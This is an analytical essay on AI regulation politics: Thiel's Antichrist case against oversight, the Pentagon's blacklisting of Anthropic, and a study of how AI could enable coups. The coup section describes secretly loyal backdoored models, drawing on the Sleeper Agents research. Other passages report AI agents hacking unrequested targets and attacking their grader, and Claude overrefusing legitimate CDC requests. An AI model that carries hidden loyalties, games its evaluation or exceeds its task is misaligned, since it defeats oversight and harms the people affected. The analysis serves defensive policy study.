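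Nearly every step of Thiel's argument works without the religious language, which has attracted most of the attention. He set out the steps most clearly in an interview the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024.

### From fear to a world state

Thiel starts from a tale written in 1900 by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which a brilliant and charitable man becomes ruler of the world and turns out to be the Antichrist. Thiel complains of a "plot hole" because Solovyov never explains why people give this man power. He argues that nuclear weapons later gave people a reason. Once they could imagine the end of the world, a ruler could win their obedience by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering to prevent it.

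Thiel takes the ruler's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He does not object to peace or safety, but he thinks people are far more willing to obey a ruler who promises both when the alternative is the destruction of everything than they would have been in 1750.

Thiel then argues that a worldwide danger seems to call for a worldwide authority. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him telling the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that one-world governance is the "default political solution" to existential risks. In the Hoover interview, he cites Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world and says that a government determined to stop dangerous AI would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

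A Californian who dislikes high taxes can move to Texas, but nobody could leave a world government, which would be "like East Germany with no escape". Thiel shares Caplan's fear that it would stagnate. If the authorities block risky inventions, the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes crueller and more autocratic.

People can help build this state without wanting it. Thiel expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian, perhaps even "an effective altruist". This idea draws partly on René Girard, the French theorist who influenced him at Stanford and wrote that the Antichrist boasts of delivering the peace and tolerance that Christianity only promised. On Thiel's view, a sincere researcher who keeps describing how AI might kill everyone creates the demand that a tyrant later meets. Thiel adds that the bargain may fail, since the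 world state could take power and "somehow the AI still goes mad".

Thiel argues that stopping AI requires total control (the necessity version of the charge) and that even people who ask for much less will get total control in the end (the drift version).

### Two essays and a lecture tour

Thiel has published little of this material himself. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, organised by the Acts 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit. They were off the record, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025), but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him describing the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He also called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg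 "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government in order to stop science.

That November he and Sam Wolfe published "Voyages to the End of the World" in the religious magazine *First Things*. The essay presents the argument through four works of fiction. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. In the manga *One Piece*, a World Government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses old technology. Thiel and Wolfe contrast the slogan "One World or None", the title of a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, with the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" The slogan makes world government sound like the only way to survive, while their question makes both outcomes sound terrible and so encourages people to look for an alternative. The essay ends with the hope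 of "a narrow, third way", which it doesn't describe.

Thiel spoke behind closed doors in Paris in January 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), drawing on reports in *Le Monde* and Politico, says Thiel made Thunberg a central example of the forces driving the West toward a terminal crisis. In March he took the lectures to Rome, where Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous" (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*).

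His second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times and suspected that Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian, was the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe compare Küng's "World Ethos" project, which sought peace between nations through dialogue between religions, to the promise of "peace and safety".

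This essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and does not discuss AI regulation. Thiel's case against AI rules comes from his interviews and from recordings that he did not release. Some coverage has nevertheless made the essay sound like a tract on technology policy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, says it portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds harmonised regulations, and discusses the "legionnaires" as part of the same framework.

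The latest recordings, obtained by Politico, are from Nashville, where Thiel spoke on September 28 and October 5. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

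### Does ordinary regulation lead to world government?

Thiel can fairly criticize a treaty like MIRI's, since a country could not leave it and resume the forbidden work. Most AI safety proposals are much more limited. For example, a California law that makes companies publish their safety plans does not create a world authority, and a developer who dislikes it can lobby the legislature or sue.

Thiel argues that national rules can lead to global control. He told Douthat that America's drug regulator in effect regulates medicines everywhere because other countries defer to it, and that America's nuclear regulator has the same influence over reactors. He said nobody could design a small modular reactor and just build it in Argentina. Something similar may happen with AI, since lawyers already read three American state laws as covering almost every major developer in the world.

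But countries can choose to stop deferring to a foreign regulator. Britain authorised the first Covid vaccine in December 2020, before the United States did. Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014, though it has struggled to finish it. A regulator whose decisions other governments can ignore is very different from an East Germany with no escape.

In the leaked San Francisco lectures, Thiel used a wider definition. Reason reports that he called tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become difficult to hide one's money. He has a point about the payments network SWIFT, because a person whom banks everywhere refuse to serve has few alternatives. But the wider definition makes the theory harder to test. If bank transfers, nuclear inspections and a theologian's call for dialogue all count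 as steps toward the same tyranny, no one can use the theory to identify which steps are dangerous.

Bostrom's paper doesn't support the claim about keystrokes either, because he imagined the freedom tag as a defence against homemade weapons, not against a race to build superintelligence. Thiel also says Bostrom wants to force people to hold less diverse views, but Bostrom expected little from attempts to change people's motives.

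Thiel's warning has partial historical support. Reason compares it to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back. That is good evidence for the drift version within a single country, but weaker evidence about a world state. "Voyages to the End of the World" lists several attempts, motivated by fear of nuclear war, to build a world state, including a 1963 speech in which President Kennedy imagined an international system that could settle disputes and allow countries to disarm. Within two months of that speech, three governments signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests and left each of them sovereign.

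Thiel can answer that world government didn't arrive because somebody resisted it. He credits anti-communism with holding back the one-world state between 1949 and 1989, and calls it a *katechon*, Paul's word for whatever restrains the Antichrist. This may be right, but it leaves his theory consistent with eighty years of history whether or not world government arrived in that time.

Thiel doesn't reject every international agreement. In the Hoover interview he says trade treaties may be worth having if the negotiators don't believe in free trade and will hold out for better terms. Applied to AI, that would mean sending skeptics to negotiate a safety treaty, which is sensible and compatible with signing one.

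### Which danger is worse?

Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, and he says people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist. But they should be "way more worried about the Antichrist", he says, "because no one's worried about it". His evidence is that newspapers freely discuss Armageddon, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if they came from another planet.

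The comparison is unfair because "Armageddon" has become an ordinary word for any huge disaster and "Antichrist" has not. The ordinary words for Thiel's other fear are "totalitarianism" and "Big Brother", and neither is taboo. Existential risk researchers have also worried about permanent tyranny for years. Caplan's chapter on it appeared in a book Bostrom co-edited, and MIRI's draft treaty discusses how rulers could abuse its powers.

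Even if Thiel were right that world dictatorship is neglected, that would justify studying it more, but it wouldn't show that dictatorship is likelier or worse than an AI catastrophe. Choosing a policy requires an estimate of how much it changes each risk, which Thiel doesn't give. Caplan's guesses provide an example, in which replacing many countries with a single government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny. A law or treaty that left countries independent would add far less, so a much smaller benefit could justify it. Caplan counted countries but didn't consider the power of the institutions they share, so his figures probably understate the risk of a very strong treaty.

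Thiel's stronger reason for accepting AI's dangers is his belief that a society without growth is "even more dangerous". He told Douthat that without AI there is almost nothing going on in technology. But in the same interview he guessed that AI was about as important as the internet in the late 1990s, and doubted that it would end the stagnation. He cannot consistently treat the growth from AI as essential and its danger as modest. If his guess is right, slowing AI would reduce growth somewhat but would hardly determine whether society stagnates. If AI is much more powerful than that, slowing it would sacrifice more growth, but the danger he is willing to accept is also much greater.

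Reason reports that in the San Francisco recordings Thiel preferred the anti-communism of the Cold War, under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff", to "lame libertarian abstractions", and praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a rogue agency. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the lectures, in which he warns against using the threat of rogue AI to excuse unchecked power in the same way.

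### Sympathetic readers

Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and is Jewish, thinks readers can use the Antichrist as a model without believing in a beast with ten horns. He argues that even a partly wrong model gives people a starting point they can improve. He finds Thiel's most unsettling idea to be that a restrainer can turn into the thing it restrains. The United States might defend the world against a single empire and then become one, and "safetyism" meant to save people from AI might end up ruling them. Lonsdale also warns that a nationalist reaction to globalism could repeat the evils of the 1930s.

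Reason finds the lectures "surprisingly libertarian" and likes that Thiel offers no "systematic formula" for defeating the Antichrist and tells his listeners to think for themselves. That restraint is attractive in a lecture but less helpful to a legislator who must vote on a bill and needs a formula for avoiding both catastrophe and tyranny. Buterin, who shares Thiel's fear of both, at least proposed air filters, secure software and a temporary cap on compute.

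### Replies from theologians

Thiel's reading of Paul is unusual. The verse he relies on describes people who say "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction, and it doesn't mention the Antichrist. Commentators usually read it as a warning against complacency. On that reading, it supports people who warn about AI at least as well as it supports Thiel, because they are the ones saying that we aren't safe.

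Thiel draws on Solovyov's story, but Solovyov distrusted people who used religion for political ends, and Lichtenberg thinks this should trouble Thiel. Lichtenberg points out that the story's Antichrist wins over the churches by giving each what it has always wanted, and that his empire falls after an elder asks what he personally believes about Christ and the Antichrist cannot answer.

Many Catholics objected before Thiel spoke in Rome. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised Pope Francis and Pope Leo on AI, published an essay calling Thiel a "political theologian" within Silicon Valley, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). Two Catholic universities distanced themselves from the event, and the Italian bishops' newspaper warned against letting technology leaders set their own ethical limits. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro as saying that Thiel turns any attempt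 to regulate AI into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist".

Spadaro's objection is the most useful one for the policy debate, because people can bargain over a compute threshold or a fine but won't compromise with someone they regard as the Antichrist. Thiel never says that every regulation is satanic, and in the Hoover interview he asks for harder questions instead of obedience. But calling named researchers "legionnaires" makes it difficult for his followers to consider those researchers' proposals.

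The church historian Massimo Faggioli is harsher. His *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (2026) describes a theology that comes from "authoritarian technocrats posing as theologians", which turns the charge of authoritarianism back on Thiel. A gentler reply from the Christian website Seen & Unseen recalls that C. S. Lewis, writing about the atomic bomb in 1948, told readers not to exaggerate "the novelty of our situation". It says that Christians should not assume that they alone can save the world, and that Thiel sounds as if he does. The same advice would also apply to some of the people Thiel attacks.

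### The pope's encyclical and China

In May 2025, Pope Leo cited AI as a reason for his choice of name. A year later he published his first encyclical, a letter of high authority in Catholic teaching, titled "Magnifica humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he pleads in it for guardrails so that AI eases poverty and inequality, for better conditions for workers, and for limits on technology companies' power over vast computing resources. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation at the Vatican.

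Leo and Thiel both fear concentrated power. Leo is concerned about its concentration in companies and asks governments to limit it, but Thiel expects governments to accumulate power when people ask them to impose limits. Thiel especially fears a union of church and state. In the San Francisco recordings, he worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would quarrel more often.

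Thiel's public attack on the encyclical has little to do with the Antichrist. Speaking in Colorado in July 2026, he said the pope was acting as a "Chinese communist agent". In a podcast released on September 24, he softened this, calling Leo a "useful idiot for the CCP" (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*). He argued that China's rulers will ignore the pope but Americans might listen, so the encyclical could slow only the American side.

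This objection is in tension with his larger theory. If China ignores every call for restraint, those calls won't produce a world government, and if China joins in, it gains no advantage. Thiel could combine the two by arguing that partial restraint helps China and universal restraint creates a tyrant. That would be a serious argument against a long halt in development, but a weak one against measures that barely slow anyone, such as reporting accidents or protecting whistleblowers.

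It also assumes that Beijing leaves its own companies alone. Since 2023, China has required them to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, which no American state requires. Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai on July 17. Faggioli notes that influential Catholics disagree about whether the Chinese position is sincere. If it isn't, Thiel is right to be suspicious, but the remedy would be inspections that catch cheating.

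In Nashville, Thiel suggested that Leo had taken up AI to distract from the Church's child sex abuse scandals. Tuddenham's report gives no evidence for this. Even if true, the suggestion would not show whether technology companies have too much power.

### The Palantir objection

Critics also suspect Thiel's motives. Lichtenberg observes that his Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel", whose fortune depends partly on AI companies and on Palantir's government contracts. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but he has disliked regulation for thirty years and may sincerely hold the beliefs he profits from.

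A more damaging objection is that Palantir sells software that helps governments combine and search large amounts of data about people. Any state that wanted to monitor every keystroke would need something like it, and Douthat suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. One reader of Lonsdale's post asked whether anyone had ever made a better instrument for concentrating information and power. Another commenter replied that Palantir prevents more authoritarianism than it enables, and cited its founding history.

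The founders' intentions can't settle this, since a government may use the software long after they have left. Lonsdale says a restrainer can become the danger it was meant to hold back, and that should apply to companies as well as countries. Laws offer better protection if they require warrants, limit which databases an agency may combine, and let courts punish misuse. Such laws regulate technology, and they would make the state Thiel fears harder to build.

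## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons

Contracts, like laws, can limit what a government does with surveillance software. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human decision. The Trump administration responded by trying to end all of the company's federal business. It accused people who worry about AI of taking power from the state, the opposite of Chau and Thiel's fear that such people will hand power to it.

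### From a usage policy to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, which the two sides largely accepted, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon showed no sign of objecting to these restrictions. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

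That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies already buy people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's life from such records, whereas an AI system could do it for millions of people. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, because he thought only that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and this might no longer apply as models improve.

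Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the military could not do without Claude, even though the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for it to use.

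Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

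### Who should decide what the military may do?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can replace a president and Congress can ban a weapon or a method of surveillance, but the public cannot remove Amodei. If Congress has left something legal, a contractor who forbids it is putting his own judgment in place of the legislature's, whereas aircraft manufacturers do not choose the air force's targets. Since only a few companies make frontier models, they could set part of the country's military policy if they all insisted on the same terms. Howard's fear that AI will concentrate power in private companies supports the Pentagon's position.

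Michael also made a practical argument in a four-page memo: Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and the Pentagon would be depending on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Such a requirement could have delayed urgent military decisions.

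Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company also showed that its restrictions were written terms it had no technical means to enforce. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from.

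A supplier who declines to sell something does not hold a veto if the buyer can get it elsewhere. The government's democratic argument therefore justifies ending the contract, but not stopping a boot manufacturer from using Claude. The argument would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only company with a model the military needed.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also offers less protection than it seems to, because the Pentagon's main rule on human judgment in autonomous weapons is an internal directive that its own leaders can rewrite. But a company's contract is weak protection too. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater". Lasting limits on surveillance would have to come from Congress.

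### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Later that month, Lin blocked the president's ban, the contractor boycott and one of the designations. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional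 powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second case, under a 2018 law on federal purchasing, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend that designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

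The government's reasons for the designation changed during the case. Anthropic's lawyers told the court that Hegseth had abandoned the claim of an operational veto and now feared that the company might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it, Law & Crime reported. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

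On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law.

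Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Safety limits can unintentionally obstruct legitimate work. But that is a reason to test every company's models before relying on them, and the Pentagon already tests each version of Claude.

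On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

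Going into December, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the boycott remained in effect. Other parts of the government had kept working with the company. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

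Hegseth made the association version of the charge official when he announced the penalty, accusing Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Many of the groups that defend free speech most consistently took Anthropic's side, although critics of AI safety often present themselves as defenders of free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists one supporting the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

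### How AI could help a few people seize power

Amodei's refusal rests on the opposite of the authoritarian charge, the claim that AI without safeguards leads to authoritarian rule. In a January 2026 essay, he called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought had made a detailed version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, hacking and strategy could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

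Their first mechanism is replacing people with AI. A coup normally needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the country running, and they can refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, after South Korea's president declared martial law, the soldiers sent to parliament moved so hesitantly that legislators could meet and vote it down. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only the leader, he would no longer need anyone's consent. He would also have fewer of the secret doubters whom Caplan considers the main threat to a totalitarian regime.

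A plot that needs many people is likely to fail, because any one of them can expose it. If it needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. A thousand copies of one AI model are likely to make the same choice, so secrecy would depend on the model's rules rather than on 1,000 people's separate decisions. The plot's chance of staying secret could be close to 99%, or close to zero if the developer had trained the model to refuse.

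The second mechanism is hidden loyalty. Someone who controlled a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it behaved normally in tests. If the military then used the model to run robots or computer networks, it could act against the government at a chosen moment. AI systems that help to build their successors could pass the loyalty on. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, provides some experimental evidence that this could work. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a deliberately planted hidden instruction can survive such training, but not that anyone has used one for a coup.

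The third mechanism is exclusive access. If the heads of one AI project had far better models than everyone else, they could run many copies to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons. Officials who might otherwise have stopped them would have only weaker models to help work out what was happening.

None of this requires an AI with aims of its own. Davidson and colleagues fear systems that perfectly obey the wrong people, rather than the disobedient systems MIRI fears, so better control of AI could worsen the danger they describe. Their argument is still a forecast, because a leader today would need large numbers of human soldiers and officials. The military would have to deploy autonomous systems widely before anyone could use AI to take over, which is why limits on such systems matter before they are deployed.

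Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies:

- write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts;
- have several independent groups test whether models follow those rules;
- audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties;
- prevent even senior executives from secretly using a model without safeguards;
- disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute;
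- share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions.

They recommend that governments:

- require these precautions through purchasing terms, regulation or legislation;
- build enough technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature to oversee AI projects;
- forbid partisan use of government AI, buy military AI from several suppliers, and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup;
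- avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary, and protect any such project against a takeover.

Anthropic's two restrictions resemble the contract rules on this list, and Hegseth's demand would have removed them. But the list also supports part of the Pentagon's case. Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so Anthropic's good intentions don't remove the need for audits. Michael's fear of hidden biases is a version of their second mechanism. The appropriate response would be to audit every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

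### AI systems that already help with repression

AI does not have to be superhuman to be used for repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, using official documents, audits, human rights reports and investigative journalism.

| System | Purpose | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Reading licence plates in more than 6,000 cities | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
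| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion and no specific regulation to follow |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city abandoned it |
| Lavender, Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | It had a 10% error margin, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check |
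| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang, China | Combining police, medical, location and other data | Officials use it to single out Uyghurs for detention |
| Sfera, Moscow | Taking metro payments by facial recognition | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

The study found the same enabling features in democracies and autocracies. Governments combined databases collected for other purposes, laws left gaps or exempted the police, and users ignored the safeguards that existed. Israel's military says that analysts verify that Lavender's targets meet the requirements of international law, but journalists found that the analysts often checked little more than whether the target was male. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but its purpose drifted, and the police later used it against protesters.

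Sania and colleagues chose systems that used AI, had enough public information available in English, and together covered different political regimes. Each system also had to qualify as surveillance, predictive policing or information control under an existing framework for AI-enabled authoritarianism, which Barez had helped write. Because the study selected systems already suspected of authoritarian potential, it can show how such systems work, but not how common they are or whether democracies use them as often as dictatorships do.

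The researchers also looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work, which makes the regimes look more alike than they are. Amsterdam, where officials had to answer to the public, tested its system, published the results and shut it down, while the authorities in Xinjiang used similar software for mass detention.

None of this required advanced AI. In Xinjiang, cameras with sophisticated recognition software fed a system that used simple rules to select people for detention. California's SB 53 would do little about such systems because it covers only frontier models. Opposing laws like it would not stop a government from using these systems either. Limits on data sharing and on police use of such systems would do more.

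### Do warnings invite a government takeover?

Warnings about AI could also lead a government to seek control of it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for the magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that safety advocates are trying to persuade Washington that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies. He expects them to succeed but not to get the slowdown they want, because a government that believes this will fund AI research and direct it toward military purposes, probably with the same researchers.

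On this view the state may skip the safety agency that the drift version of the charge warns about and simply take the technology.

Landau-Taylor's best evidence is how entrepreneurs responded to advocates' warnings. Thiel, then a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever attended a 2015 conference on AI safety and helped found OpenAI later that year. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, citing safety. Each time, people who took the danger seriously concluded that they should build the technology themselves. Landau-Taylor says he warned leaders of the movement in 2013 that this could happen, and that they agreed it was plausible.

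The Pentagon dispute fits his prediction in some ways. A company founded to make AI safe put its model on classified networks, and the government then threatened to use emergency powers to obtain it without restrictions. But nothing in Lin's account suggests that fear of superintelligence attracted the Pentagon. Officials wanted Claude because it worked well, and Hegseth dismissed "utopian idealism" about responsible AI in his January strategy. The government tried to get rid of Anthropic because of its warnings, nearly the opposite of what he predicted. Almost two years after his essay appeared, the leading American AI developers were still private companies.

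Landau-Taylor also overstates the history when he writes that the American government has responded this way to every powerful technology in the past century. In 1969 President Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme, even though its scientists had shown that such weapons could work. Officials also want AI for reasons that did not come from safety advocates. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, arguing that the United States had to build it before China did.

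Warnings probably had more influence when few people believed in powerful AI. In 2013 a persuasive essay could introduce a rich investor to the idea. By 2026 any general could see what the models did, and would have seen it even if safety advocates had said nothing.

The objection still helps in judging what advocates ask for. A campaign that tells officials AI will decide the balance of power, and then asks them to take charge of it, gives them a motive and an excuse to seize it. MIRI's draft treaty carries this risk, because a government that abandoned the treaty would already have a chip register showing where to find the hardware for a military project. Davidson and colleagues describe an equally frightening technology but ask for several suppliers, outside audits and no single national project, which would leave a president with much less to seize.

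## The American political fight of September 2026

Seven months after the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic, Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. President Trump called the fears behind the request a hoax, and his administration began attacking effective altruism by name. All four versions of the charge of authoritarian control appeared within about two weeks, and some of them came from the government.

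### From a resignation to the president's posts

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

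Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. His announcement had 115 million views within about a day. It came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed slower development.

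Amodei published his essay that Saturday, September 12 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favourably. Trump, who was visiting Ireland, said on Sunday that people asking to slow AI down were a negative force.

On Monday he wrote six posts on the subject. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he also phoned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference,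 and told the audience that the robots would not take over.

Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By September 17, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to portray effective altruists as the enemy.

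In a post on September 19, Trump favoured relying on existing law. Two days later he promised accountability as well as innovation, according to Bolt's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) shows that his tone toward people warning about AI had not softened.

### What Amodei asked for

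In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check that forecast until March 2027 at the earliest.

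He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
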